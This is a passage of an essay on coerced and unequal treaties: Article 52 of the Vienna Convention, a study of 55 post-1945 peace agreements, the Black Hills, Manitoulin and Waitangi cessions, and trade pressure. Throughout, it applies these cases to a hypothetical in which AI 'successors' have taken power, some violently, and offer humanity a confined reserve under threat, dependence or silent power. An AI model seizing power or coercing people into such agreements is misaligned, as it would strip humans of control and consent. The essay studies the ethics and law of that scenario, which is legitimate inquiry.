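"Force" means armed force. A threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, so the threat version of the reserve offer would clearly count as an unlawful threat. The silent-power version probably wouldn't. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that being able and willing to use them as a deterrent may or may not be an unlawful threat. Merely having overwhelming power is even further from a threat. The law is therefore narrower than Dougherty's account of consent, on which fear of a punishment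 that nobody threatened can invalidate an agreement. This narrowness may suit treaties better than it suits consent, because diplomats need a rule that outsiders can apply without knowing what a frightened government privately believed.

The force must also be unlawful. The Charter allows force in self-defence or with Security Council authorization. A state that repels an invasion may therefore impose terms on the invader, if it stays within the limits of lawful self-defence. Two treaties with the same wording, signed by equally desperate governments, can differ in validity because of who attacked whom. The nightclub cases followed the same pattern.

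Rasmussen argues that the Security Council can approve a coerced agreement afterwards. It seems to have done so with the Minsk Agreements of 2014 and 2015, in which Ukraine promised greater autonomy to its eastern regions after Russia had seized Crimea and parts of the Donbas. But the Council could not approve a treaty whose contents broke one of the few peremptory norms of international law, which no treaty can override. These norms probably include a separate ban on annexing territory by force.

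Article 52 doesn't specify who must have used the force. Read literally, it might void a treaty between a threatened country and its protector, since the country signed because someone else was about to attack. But countries join defensive alliances for this reason, and nobody thinks those alliances are void. Scholars such as Yoram Dinstein read the article, as it applies to peace treaties, as covering only terms that an aggressor imposes on its victim. On that reading, Article 52 would not void the protection version unless the successors had sent the rivals themselves.

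Deciding whether force caused a treaty is harder. An attack is always a cause of the peace treaty that follows, because without the war there would be no treaty. If that were enough to invalidate a treaty, almost any concession to a former aggressor would be void forever. Rasmussen therefore argues for a test like "proximate cause" in Anglo-American law, which excludes causes that are too remote. Suppose State X invades a border region of State Y, the war ends in stalemate, and both armies go home. Much later, with neither side threatening to fight, the two states submit the boundary to adjudication and sign a treaty that gives X some of what it wanted. The invasion is part of the treaty's history, but fear of X may no longer be the reason Y signs.

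The idea could apply to successors who had taken power violently and offered humanity a reserve two centuries later. But the example depends on the threat having receded as well as on time having passed. Successors could not withdraw their superiority the way a state can withdraw an army. They could make it harder to use, perhaps by giving humans control of the defences around the Solar System, but it is hard to think of a step they couldn't reverse.

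A coerced treaty is void as a whole, so nobody can keep the good clauses and drop the bad ones. In nearly every system of private law, duress makes a contract only voidable, so the victim can choose whether to enforce it, as Loral could with Austin. Lauterpacht wanted to deny coerced states that choice, and wrote in 1953 that the victim's acquiescence was "irrelevant". He reasoned that voidness is meant to deter coercion as well as protect the victim, because states have less reason to force a treaty on another state if it will be worthless whatever the victim says.

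This could hurt humans in a reserve. The Vienna Convention preserves any obligation that exists independently of the void treaty, but humans would lose anything extra that the successors had promised, such as Mars. Rasmussen admits that the rule can work against the state it is supposed to protect. In practice, a victim may choose to keep performing a void agreement. In 1981 the US Department of Justice advised that the agreements that freed the American hostages in Iran were probably void under Article 52, and President Reagan complied with them anyway. Humans could also choose to keep their side of a void treaty, but they could not use it to hold the successors to theirs.

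### Who may say that a treaty is void

The Vienna Convention sets out a procedure for challenging treaties, so it isn't clear that any country can simply ignore a coerced treaty, even if the treaty never had any force. Only a party to the treaty can begin the procedure, which leads to a conciliation commission whose recommendations aren't binding.

Some states at the conference worried that governments would escape inconvenient treaties by falsely claiming they had been coerced. That is a good reason to want a neutral ruling, but if a ruling were always necessary, a state that had extorted a treaty could keep it in force by refusing to cooperate. As a compromise, Rasmussen proposes that other states may immediately decline to recognize the treaty, but in practice have a duty to decline only once a body such as the International Court of Justice has ruled.

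The coerced state may be the least willing to complain, because a complaint could restart the war. So Rasmussen looks for ways that other states could bring the case. Russia and Ukraine have both made reservations that would block a direct challenge to a treaty between them. But suppose Ukraine ceded land under a void treaty, and Russia then sold grain from that land to a third country. A fourth country might sue the buyer, and the Court would have to decide whether the grain was Russia's to sell. Nobody has tried this, and the Court might refuse to rule on Ukraine's interests when Ukraine is not a party to the case.

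Humans in a reserve would have the same reason to keep quiet. They would have to complain to the party they feared, and there might be no outside party to turn to.

### Fifty-five peace agreements

To find out how states have behaved under the new rule, Rasmussen compiled 55 peace agreements from 41 conflicts that ended in or after 1945. Rasmussen started with Correlates of War, a standard dataset of wars, and added 22 conflicts it left out. The agreements treat territory as follows.

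| What happened to territory | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Control didn't change, or the old borders returned | 17 |
| Control changed, but legal title didn't | 14 |
| A boundary commission or later ruling settled the title | 12 |
| The settlement after the Second World War redrew an Axis state's borders | 5 |
| A newly independent state received sovereignty | 4 |
| Existing states exchanged territory under the agreement | 3 |

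Legal title therefore changed hands in 24 cases, but only three were transfers between existing states under the peace agreement itself, and none of the three was a simple case of conquest. Spain ceded land around its enclave of Ifni to Morocco in 1958, and the Netherlands gave up western New Guinea to Indonesia in 1962. Morocco and Indonesia both said the colonial power should have handed over the land at independence. In 1990, two years after a ceasefire, Iraq accepted Iranian territorial claims because it wanted to concentrate on its war over Kuwait.

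Rasmussen also finds three cases where an aggressor arguably gained title from its victim. Two are again Ifni and western New Guinea. The third is the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which ended with the Algiers Agreement of 2000. A neutral commission awarded each country part of the disputed land, although a later ruling under the same agreement found that Eritrea had attacked unlawfully in 1998.

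Concessions of other kinds are also rare. Twenty-four agreements contain military or political commitments, but these arguably favour the aggressor in only four. The four are the Moscow Protocol that the Soviet Union forced on Czechoslovakia after invading in 1968, a 2002 agreement that let Ugandan troops stay temporarily in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the two Minsk Agreements.

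No international body has invalidated any of the 55 treaties under Article 52, and no party has formally asked one to. (In 2019 the International Court of Justice did refuse to treat the detachment of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius as freely agreed, but that concerned a colony, not a peace treaty.) This record is equally consistent with the view that states obey the rule so well that nobody has had to enforce it and the view that nobody would enforce it if the need arose.

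Rasmussen calls the study descriptive. Wars of conquest became less common after 1945 for many reasons, and the data can't separate the effect of Article 52 from the others. Classifying the aggressors also depended partly on judgement. An authoritative body had found the use of force unlawful in 22 cases. In 24 more, Rasmussen had to decide whether it was plausibly unlawful by asking who first used force abroad and whether they were credibly defending their own territory.

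The study's biggest limitation for our purposes is that it counts only formal agreements between states, so it misses conquerors who take land without asking for a signature. The 14 cases where control changed without title suggest that states may respond to the rule by keeping what they have taken without making an agreement. The study also leaves out agreements between an invading state and the government that replaced its enemy, such as those the United States made with Iraq and Afghanistan. Successors who wanted a compliant human signatory might well begin by replacing the government.

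### Deterrence without anyone to withhold recognition

Burlamaqui asked what helps once a war has started, whereas Rasmussen asks what prevents wars and argues that a rule can be worth having even if it makes some wars harder to end. If aggressors know that they can't obtain good title by force, they have less to gain from attacking. Allowing exceptions would encourage a successful extorter to make further demands. It would also show other states that the rule can be broken, removing uncertainty that had helped to deter them. Over time, it would weaken the habit of seeing one's own interests as tied to a lawful order.

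The historical evidence for the claim about extorters is mixed. Munich and Minsk support it, since in each case a larger attack followed the concessions. But Finland ceded about a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union after two wars between 1939 and 1944, then stayed independent and at peace with the Soviet Union until it dissolved. Ceasefires that leave title unsettled can also fail. Rasmussen notes that India and Pakistan came close to a major war over Kashmir in 2025, more than 75 years after their first ceasefire line there.

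Rasmussen also accepts that the rule has a drawback. An aggressor who can't get valid concessions might refuse to negotiate, or demand harsher terms to make up for the doubtful title. The political philosopher Daniel Schwartz has suggested that this harms weaker states more than strong ones, which seems plausible because weaker states are more likely to need a way to surrender.

Refusing to recognize coerced treaties deters only aggressors who would gain from conquest with recognition but lose without it. Suppose conquering a province costs an aggressor 75. Holding it is worth 60, and recognition by other countries is worth another 30 because it brings trade, investment and secure borders. If coerced treaties bind, the conquest is worth 90 and the aggressor attacks. If no one will recognize the treaty, the conquest is worth only 60 and the aggressor doesn't attack. But if conquest costs only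 50, it attacks either way.

Refusing to recognize coerced treaties probably wouldn't deter the successors from conquest. They could conquer with almost no effort or loss, and the rest of the cosmos would be just as useful to them without a treaty. There would also be no outsiders to withhold trade or refuse to buy goods from conquered territory. Humans could refuse recognition themselves, but they are the victims, and nonrecognition was meant to give others a way to respond when the victim couldn't resist. So the best argument for making coerced treaties void doesn't apply when one side holds nearly all the power.

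Burlamaqui's argument doesn't carry over very well either. His victor needs the loser's promise because the loser might recover and fight again. Successors who could defeat humanity at any time wouldn't need to destroy it for their own security, whether or not its promises were binding. Like Hobbes's case for covenants, his argument applies only while humans can still do damage. Once they can't, only Grotius's moral reservation still applies.

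Deterrence could still work in two situations. The first is a world with several groups of successors that deal with each other. They could act as the League or the United Nations did by refusing to recognize gains that any of them extorted from humans, though the League's members did little more than refuse recognition, and Japan kept Manchuria until 1945. The second involves Bostrom's cosmic host. Successors who expected to meet older and stronger civilizations might care how those civilizations would regard the way they had acquired their galaxies, although nobody has yet observed such a civilization.

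Nonrecognition can have value even when it deters nobody. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and controlled them until 1991, but much of the world never formally accepted the annexation. When Soviet power collapsed, the three countries could resume their old statehood rather than found new states. Their claim had survived for half a century without any force behind it. But they recovered only because the occupier grew weak, and humans could not count on the power that ruled them weakening in the same way.

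### Ukraine

Russia's war on Ukraine is the clearest test so far of whether the rule holds when it is inconvenient. Rasmussen concludes that a treaty would be void if it ceded Ukrainian land in exchange for peace or bound Ukraine to neutrality or disarmament. A plain ceasefire would be lawful because Russia already has a duty to stop fighting, but Russia would still have to withdraw. A later treaty with some concessions might also be valid if it followed a long and stable ceasefire or if the Security Council approved it. Neither condition would be likely to make a formal cession of territory valid.

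Negotiators have spent the autumn of 2026 on proposals of this kind. *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (Meduza, 2026), which relays a report in The Economist, describes an American plan in October that would have demilitarized the Donbas and had Ukraine drop its bid to join NATO. In return, Ukraine would get investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would get eased sanctions. In November, President Zelenskyy said that American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in exchange for joining NATO (*U.S. sought Donbas withdrawal for NATO seat, Zelenskyy says*, YAC News, 2026).

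These plans differ from a simple exchange of land for peace because Ukraine would receive something valuable from countries that didn't attack it. That might make the bargain worth accepting, but it doesn't obviously make the bargain valid. Rasmussen discusses a similar proposal and replies that NATO membership was never Russia's to grant or deny. Ukraine would still be giving Russia land in exchange for an end to the attack, whatever other countries gave Ukraine.

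The timing of a ceasefire also matters, because it can weaken the link between the force and the signature only if it comes before the treaty. Putin rejected a full or partial ceasefire on 19 November while talks continued, according to h.ua's *Кремль визнав контроль над Києвом і більшою частиною України кінцевою метою війни* (2026), a summary from a Ukrainian news site. There was still no settlement on 3 December, when the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner described how to get Putin to negotiate in good faith, according to Костенко's *Віткофф і Кушнер розповіли, як примусити Путіна до "добросовісних" перемовин* (2026).

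### One-sided terms

Article 52 concerns how a treaty came about, not whether its terms are fair. An invader might force its victim to sign a treaty that simply restores the old border, and a poor country might freely accept very lopsided terms. The idea of an unequal treaty concerns the terms, although the treaties that gave rise to it usually involved force as well.

Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanking on China in 1842, at the end of the First Opium War. China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid an indemnity of 21 million silver dollars. Under the treaty and a supplement signed the next year, British subjects in China answered to British officials rather than Chinese courts, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. China also lost the power to set its own tariffs, which foreign governments held at around five percent. These terms made later treaties of this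 type notorious. Ding, in *Unequal Treaties Revisited*, describes similar arrangements elsewhere in East Asia, beginning in Japan with the Treaty of Kanagawa, which an American fleet obtained in 1854. In 1876 Japan imposed such a treaty on Korea.

Most-favoured-nation clauses linked these treaties, so that any privilege China gave one power went automatically to the others. If France won the right to trade at a new port, Britain got the same right without asking for it or giving anything in return. China therefore could not end a privilege by persuading one power to give it up. The clause usually bound only China, so Chinese merchants in London gained nothing from it.

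Losing control of tariffs and courts was in some ways worse than losing territory. An indemnity ends once it is paid, but a government that can't tax imports or try foreigners for crimes is less able to improve its position later. The same objection applies to a reserve whose inhabitants are comfortable but can never get more matter or energy. If humans negotiated with several groups of successors, a one-way most-favoured-nation clause would make this worse, because any right they granted one group in an emergency, such as mining a moon, would pass to all the others.

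Japan ended its unequal treaties by persuading the foreign powers to replace them. It adopted legal codes on European models so that foreign governments could no longer object to its courts. In 1894 Britain signed a new treaty giving up extraterritoriality from 1899, and other powers followed. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, more than fifty years after losing it.

China took a century to end its unequal treaties. In 1926 it announced that its 1865 treaty with Belgium had ended, although the treaty let only Belgium ask for revisions. Belgium took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, but dropped the case before the judges ruled because the two countries had negotiated a new treaty. The United States recognized China's right to set its own tariffs in 1928. Britain and the United States gave up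 extraterritoriality in 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan. Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997 under a 1984 agreement.

The stronger states gave up their treaty privileges in Japan after it had become a power in its own right, and in China after it had become a useful ally. No court freed either country by declaring the treaties invalid. Humans in a reserve couldn't expect either change, since the terms would limit how strong they could become. If unequal terms usually end because power shifts, an agreement that prevents any shift needs to include a way to revise its terms from the start.

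### Is inequality itself a defect?

Chinese and Soviet lawyers held that the content of unequal treaties made them non-binding. The Soviet government renounced many of the tsars' privileges in China after the revolution, and Soviet jurists later taught that the duty to keep treaties didn't apply to unequal ones. When the Communists took power in China in 1949, they announced that they would examine the previous government's treaties and decide which to recognize, cancel, revise or renegotiate.

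Both governments applied the doctrine selectively. As Rasmussen notes, the Soviet Union argued for a broad ban on coerced treaties while holding the Baltic states and large parts of Poland. China had lost large territories to Russia in the treaties of 1858 and 1860. It called these treaties unequal, yet in the 1960s it offered to use them as the basis for settling the border. So calling a treaty unequal often served as a demand to renegotiate it. This is closer to voidability than to the automatic voidness of Article 52, and it leaves the weaker party free to keep terms that suit it.

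The doctrine of unequal treaties never became a general rule of treaty law, and the Vienna Convention doesn't invalidate a treaty just because its terms are one-sided. One reason is that inequality is hard to measure. A reserve agreement could look reciprocal on paper, since each side promises to stay out of the other's space. The inequality appears only when we compare the humans' one planetary system with the other side's four billion galaxies. Even then, how much humans gave up depends on what they would have had if they had refused.

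A better test might be who can change or enforce the terms. Tariffs, courts and revision clauses are easier to examine than the value of a galaxy. Even the unconditional version of the offer could do badly on this test. If only the successors could interpret the boundary, judge breaches and propose amendments, the agreement would have the main defects of the treaty port system, even though nobody had signed it out of fear.

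### Pressure without armies

Many developing countries came to the Vienna conference believing that a state could coerce another just as effectively through trade as through war. Nineteen states proposed an amendment to include economic and political pressure in what became Article 52. The Soviet bloc and much of the Global South supported the amendment, but most industrialized democracies opposed it. The sponsors withdrew it, and the conference instead adopted a non-binding declaration condemning the use of military, political or economic pressure to obtain a treaty.

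A country that sells most of its exports to one buyer may be no freer to refuse that buyer's terms than a country facing a small invasion is to refuse the invader's. But in nearly every trade negotiation, someone might take their business elsewhere, so a rule against all economic pressure would put many ordinary treaties in doubt. Enoch's examples of the drug company and the thief suggest distinguishing between refusing to trade when you have no duty to trade and taking away something the other side is entitled to.

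The trade agreements that the United States announced with Cambodia and Malaysia in October 2025 are a current test. According to Ding, under these agreements countries that align their trade policy with the United States against China escape American trade restrictions. The obligations are uneven, with most provisions beginning "Cambodia shall" or "Malaysia shall". For example, Cambodia promises not to challenge certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States makes almost no matching promise, but the corresponding clause for Malaysia binds both sides. Cambodia must also act against "unfair practices" by companies on its territory that third countries own or control.

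On the usual reading of Article 52, these agreements are not void for coercion, because nobody threatened armed force. Ding sees a growing gap between this narrow definition and the way states now pressure each other, through tariffs, market access and control of supply chains. The Cambodian clause is troubling regardless of how the United States obtained it, because it removes one of the few places where a small country can argue with a large one on roughly equal terms.

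The threat of tariffs is also more than a refusal to do business, because WTO members have promised each other not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings. Unless an exception applies, a member that threatens to exceed its ceiling is threatening to break that promise to get a better deal. Austin did the same when it threatened to stop supplying Loral, and a court treated that as duress. So a rule narrower than the one the 19 states wanted might cover economic threats to violate existing obligations but not ordinary hard bargaining.

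Much of the original pressure has since changed form. The US Supreme Court ruled President Trump's sweeping global tariffs illegal, and his administration turned to other tools, according to The Star's *Trump’s new US tariff wall shakes up winners, losers lineup* (2026). The ruling doesn't show that Malaysia was free in October 2025. Dougherty observes that when a man is made to dance at gunpoint, it makes no difference to his consent if the gun turns out to be unloaded. The ruling also doesn't show that the tariffs wronged Malaysia, since the Court was applying American law.

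Malaysia had signed but not ratified its trade pact with the United States, so it had time to reconsider. Trade between the two countries rose 10.1 percent in the first four months of 2026 without the pact in force (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). In July the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Later that month the United States put new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies, including a 10 percent tariff on Malaysia for which it cited forced labour (Xinhua, *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM*, 2026). By late November Johari expected talks to last into the first quarter of 2027 and wanted to cap the total tariff on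 Malaysian goods at 19 percent (Free Malaysia Today, *Kadar tarif*, 2026).

Successors might not need armed force either. If they grew the food and ran the power stations, they could say they would stop unless humans signed. Article 52 would not invalidate the resulting treaty, but most accounts of duress would count this as duress if humans were entitled to the food and power or the successors had made them dependent on them. A delay between signing and ratifying would let humans see whether the supplies kept coming while they hesitated. The delay would help much less if the successors could switch to another form of pressure in the meantime, as the United States did with its tariffs.

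## How Indigenous nations were brought to sign land cessions

In 1876, Congress voted to stop the government rations that many Sioux depended on unless they gave up the Black Hills of South Dakota. The result was one of many land-cession treaties and agreements, which record an Indigenous nation as giving up land, often while keeping a smaller reserved area. Porter (2021), in *Treatied space*, counts more than 600 US treaty documents between the Revolution and the start of the twentieth century, of which only 367 have undisputed status.

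A government usually began by making itself the only lawful buyer. In British North America, the Royal Proclamation of 1763 barred settlers from buying Indigenous land and let the Crown buy it only at a public meeting. This protected nations from private swindlers, but it also prevented them from seeking a better price than the Crown's. A governor or a group of commissioners would then come to a gathering, speak through interpreters, and offer some mix of goods, annual payments, schools, and protection of the land the nation kept. Refusing seldom kept things as they were, because settlers were often already moving in.

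Porter stresses that Indigenous peoples held military and political supremacy in their own regions for most of the eighteenth century, and early treaties reflect that. The Black Hills agreement came much later, after the balance of power had changed.

### The Black Hills

The Sioux got unusually good terms in the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which ended the Powder River War they had fought to keep settlers off their land. The US Supreme Court described those terms in 1980 when it reviewed what followed, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (reproduced by FindLaw). The United States set aside the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". It also promised to keep unauthorised people out and to supply rations for four years. The Sioux gave up their right to occupy land outside the reservation but could still hunt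 on some of it while the buffalo lasted.

They also gained a safeguard against later sales. Article XII, as excerpted in Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, made any cession of reservation land invalid unless "at least three-fourths of all the adult male Indians" with an interest in it signed, so the signatures of a few willing chiefs would not be enough.

Even under this treaty, the Sioux may have given up more land than they meant to. According to the journalist Wilkins, the Indian Claims Commission, a federal body that heard tribal grievances, found in 1976 that the treaty had ceded a vast area contrary to what the Sioux understood. Frank Star Comes Out, president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, says American negotiators added the words ceding the land after the chiefs had signed.

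After an army expedition in 1874, prospectors rushed to the Black Hills for gold. The next year a commission offered the Sioux $400,000 a year in rent, or $6 million to buy the Hills. Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and wouldn't take less than $70 million, so the talks failed. The Indian Claims Commission later put the land's 1877 market value at $17.1 million, about three times the government's purchase offer and a quarter of what the Sioux had asked.

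In November 1875 President Grant secretly decided that the army would stop keeping miners out of the Black Hills. A month later the government ordered Sioux hunters back to their agencies by the end of January, which the winter made impossible. It then sent the army after those who hadn't returned, including people hunting where the treaty allowed it. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them completely dependent on rations.

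Congress passed the appropriations law about rations that August. In September, commissioners led by George Manypenny arrived with an agreement already written. The text on littlebighorn.info opens by citing that law as the commissioners' authority. They ignored the three-fourths rule and put the agreement only to chiefs and leading men. About ten percent of the adult men signed, under what the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains calls military duress. Congress made the agreement law in February 1877. The Sioux lost well over seven million acres and gained about 900,000 acres of grazing land. They would also receive rations until they could support themselves, as long as children went to school and people living on farmland worked.

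The government's answer to the charge of coercion was that it no longer owed the Sioux food. Their treaty right to rations had expired in 1872, and Congress had gone on paying for food anyway, a point the commissioners pressed on the chiefs. If so, the government was arguably like Enoch's drug company, which may charge for a medicine it has no duty to give away. But the government had also taken away the Sioux's means of feeding themselves. Zimmerman's account of coercive offers fits this better, since his employer first blocks every other job and then offers a bad one. In 1975 the Court of Claims likewise found that the government had practised duress on starving people.

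Annie Tallent, an early chronicler of the region whom the Supreme Court quotes, thought the Sioux should be content because they had regular food and none of the burdens of earning a living. People could say the same about a comfortable human reserve. But Tallent ignored what the Sioux could do before, including feed themselves and refuse an offer.

The Sioux couldn't sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special law in 1920, and they lost their first case in 1942. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus five percent annual interest from 1877. Simple interest of $855,000 a year over 103 years adds about $88 million, for the total of $105 million that Fortune (2024) reports.

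The courts awarded this money without cancelling the agreement. They held that Congress had taken the land by eminent domain, the power to take property for public use in return for fair compensation, but hadn't paid that compensation. They asked whether Congress had made a good-faith effort to give the Sioux the land's full value. So if Congress had paid $17.1 million in 1877, the Sioux would probably have won nothing, even though nine in ten men hadn't signed.

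The Sioux have made the costly choice to refuse the award because they say the Hills were never for sale. PBS (2011) put the fund at $1.3 billion, and Nauman (2025) puts it at over $1 billion. PBS also put unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation at more than 80 percent. When a reporter asked the Interior Department for the fund's balance, Star Comes Out called the request an underhanded way to get the tribe to "implicitly accept" the award, according to an article on ICT.

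Sioux leaders named a price for the Black Hills in 1875, but the government rejected it. Their willingness to sell at that price did not mean they agreed to sell for a quarter of it. Under the 1868 treaty, the leaders also could not have sold the Hills by themselves.

### A day on Manitoulin Island

In August 1836 Sir Francis Bond Head, the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada (now southern Ontario), visited Manitoulin Island in Lake Huron. About 1,500 Anishinaabe people had gathered there to receive the Crown's annual presents. Bond Head had come partly to collect information for London, but in a single day he obtained two land agreements.

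*Manitoulin Island Treaties* (Surtees 1986) reprints both documents, which consist of Bond Head's speeches with the chiefs' marks underneath. In one, Ottawa and Chippewa chiefs opened the Manitoulin Islands to any Indigenous people the Crown allowed to live there. In the other, the Saugeen Anishinaabe surrendered territory south of Owen Sound and agreed to move to the island or to the peninsula further north. The Crown promised them houses, help with farming, and protection of their remaining land "for ever" from white encroachment. *Marginalized by Sui Generis?* (Coyle) puts the surrendered land at 1.6 million acres. Bond Head offered no money for it, and the Crown set up an annuity only eleven years later, apparently because of protests.

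Bond Head told his listeners that if they farmed their land, others would regard it as theirs, just as a dog belongs to whoever reared it. He compared uncultivated land to a wild animal that white farmers were hunting. His argument contradicted the Royal Proclamation, which had reserved land for Indigenous nations whether or not they farmed it. Successors could argue much the same about the galaxies, since humans have never used them and the successors would.

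According to a Methodist missionary who was there, Bond Head also said that he couldn't protect the Saugeen's land, that white people would settle on it, and that "if they did not give it up they would lose it." In another account that Coyle quotes, the chiefs concluded that they were "poor and weak and must submit". According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Manitoulin Island Treaty 1836*, Bond Head had invoked the Treaty of Niagara of 1764 in his speech, hoping to draw on its associations with British protection, and afterwards approached chiefs individually. He was asking them to trust a British promise of protection while telling them that he couldn't protect their land.

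Bond Head reported that the Saugeen were pleased, but a trial judge later found that they were neither pleased nor eager and signed mainly for the promise of protection, according to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Chippewas of Nawash Unceded First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023). Surtees records that several chiefs protested for years, saying that they hadn't signed and that Bond Head had forced the others to sign by warning that settlers would take the land anyway.

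He may have believed he was helping. He wrote to London that colonists had treated Indigenous people with terrible cruelty, and that the greatest kindness would be to move them away from white people. Surtees thinks he also wanted to weaken his political opponents by opening new land to settlers, though he didn't say so. The Colonial Secretary rejected his view that Indigenous people were doomed, but approved the agreements because he thought isolation would help them. So officials who sincerely want to protect people may still fail to seek their consent fairly.

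### Duress, undue influence and treaties

Coyle compares the Saugeen chiefs with a man who pawned household utensils in London for £20. The pawnbroker refused to return them unless the man paid an illegal extra charge. He paid it, and in 1731 a court held that he had acted under compulsion. Coyle asks why the law had a settled answer about compulsion in that case but none for the cession of 1.6 million acres.

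He proposes that courts use the common law of duress as a starting point for treaties. Under that law, courts consider whether one side applied illegitimate pressure and whether the other had any reasonable alternative to agreeing. The pressure need only be one reason for agreeing, so someone who had other reasons to sign can still complain. In this respect the law is broader than Dougherty's Complaint Principle, which covers people who consent only because of the penalty. Unlike Dougherty's principle, though, the law requires that the victim had no reasonable alternative.

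Bond Head could say that he had threatened nobody and had only predicted what settlers would do. Coyle replies that the Crown had already promised in 1763 and 1764 to protect Indigenous land, so telling the Saugeen that it would protect them only if they gave up most of their territory would mean withholding something it owed them. It would also mean asking them to give something in return for the same protection twice. Under contract law, a new promise to do what one must already do is suspect, because it tempts people to exploit someone who urgently needs them to perform.

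This argument is weaker if the Crown really couldn't stop the settlers. Coyle accepts that a court would need evidence about how serious the encroachment was, and whether the Crown had contributed to it by acting or failing to act. The common law can also set aside a contract if one party knew that a third party was using illegitimate pressure to make the other sign. But the settlers weren't trying to make the Saugeen sign anything, and many would have taken the land without a treaty.

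Undue influence, a separate doctrine, doesn't require a threat. It applies when one person trusts or depends on another, as a patient does a doctor, and the stronger person uses that relationship to get agreement. If the relationship gave one side the power to dominate the other, and the deal looks suspicious, the stronger side has to show that the weaker one decided freely. Evidence that the weaker side had independent advice helps. The Crown was the only lawful buyer of Anishinaabe land, claimed to be the Anishinaabe's protector, and spoke to them as a "Great Father" to his children. Coyle therefore thinks the doctrine is especially promising for treaties, though he expects courts to examine each relationship separately.

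The doctrine of undue influence offers a way to judge the silent-power version of the reserve offer, which the standard analysis of coercion misses because nobody proposes any harm. If humans had relied on the successors for decades as doctors, lawyers and advisers, the successors would have to prove that they hadn't exploited that trust, which might be very hard. Humans would need advice from someone who understood the offer as well as the successors did but didn't depend on them, and there might be no such adviser. The doctrine would help humans much less if the successors were strangers who had arrived last week, because it generally doesn't correct unequal bargaining power between parties with no prior relationship.

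One objection to Coyle's proposal is that treaties aren't contracts, and that judging them by English legal doctrines imposes one side's law on both nations. He replies that Canadian courts already apply Canadian law to these treaties and borrow contract rules to interpret them, so they should protect Indigenous nations at least as well as they protect a pawnbroker's customer. Another objection is that courts would be judging old events by modern standards, but English judges recognized duress long before 1836.

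### Two texts at Waitangi

The Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand was defective in a different way. In early 1840 only about 2,000 Europeans lived among roughly 80,000 Māori. Britain sent William Hobson, a naval officer, to obtain a cession of sovereignty, and he brought a few officials and police. He was instructed to get the chiefs' "free and intelligent consent", and the chiefs could have sent him away. On 5 February several told him to leave. Others, including Tāmati Wāka Nene, argued that it was too late to turn the settlers back and that a governor could keep them in order. More than forty chiefs signed the next day, and more than 500 had signed by September.

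Nearly all the chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi signed a Māori text, which the missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward had translated overnight from Hobson's English draft. The chiefs give up all the rights and powers of sovereignty in the English version, but in the Māori version they give up kāwanatanga, a word made from "governor". Many chiefs knew the word from the Māori Bible, where Pontius Pilate is called a kāwana.

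The English and Māori texts differed further in the next article. In English it guaranteed the chiefs possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, while in Māori it guaranteed tino rangatiratanga, or full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and everything they treasured. A chief could reasonably conclude from the Māori text that he would go on ruling his own people while the governor controlled the British. The English text also gave the Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land, but the Māori text didn't make this clear.

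Williams knew stronger words for sovereignty than "kāwanatanga". In 1835 he had translated a declaration of independence by northern chiefs, which used "mana" in expressing sovereign authority. Historians disagree about whether he left "mana" out in 1840 because he knew the chiefs would never give it up or because he thought "kāwanatanga" was clear enough.

The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, concluded in 2014 that the chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in the north in February 1840 had agreed to share power with a governor but had not ceded sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown was sovereign in any case. There is some evidence that chiefs expected to lose authority, since speakers at Waitangi objected that the governor would be above them. But objecting to that loss isn't the same as agreeing to it, and the chiefs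 who later signed had also heard British assurances that the governor would protect their authority.

The chiefs had a lot of freedom to refuse, but they agreed only to a governor. They weren't told that the English text gave away sovereignty, and their freedom to refuse couldn't make up for that. Humans under no pressure at all could misunderstand an agreement in the same way. Suppose the successors promised to stay out of the Solar System. Humans might assume that this ruled out watching them from inside it, while the successors meant only that they wouldn't mine or settle there. Successors would be much better translators than a missionary working overnight, so an unclear word in their draft would be harder to excuse as a mistake.

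### Which defects a reserve offer would share

The table separates the defects in these cases and applies them to the four versions of the offer.

| Defect | Threat | Silent-power | Protection | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Yes | None stated, though humans may fear one | Only if the successors owe humans protection or sent the rivals | No |
| Hunger | Only if the successors control supplies | Only if the successors control supplies | Danger from the rivals plays a similar part | No, if supplies continue after a refusal |
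| Dependence | Probably | Probably | Yes, for defence | Yes, for defence |
| Mistranslation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Different ideas of land | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The 1836 agreement most resembles the protection version, since in both the stronger party warns that others will take the land and offers to guard a smaller area in exchange for the rest. But the settlers were the Crown's own subjects, whereas the successors don't control the rivals. Humans would have to take the successors' word for this, as the Saugeen had to take Bond Head's. They would therefore have good reason to ask for evidence that the successors couldn't stop the rivals before giving up land for protection.

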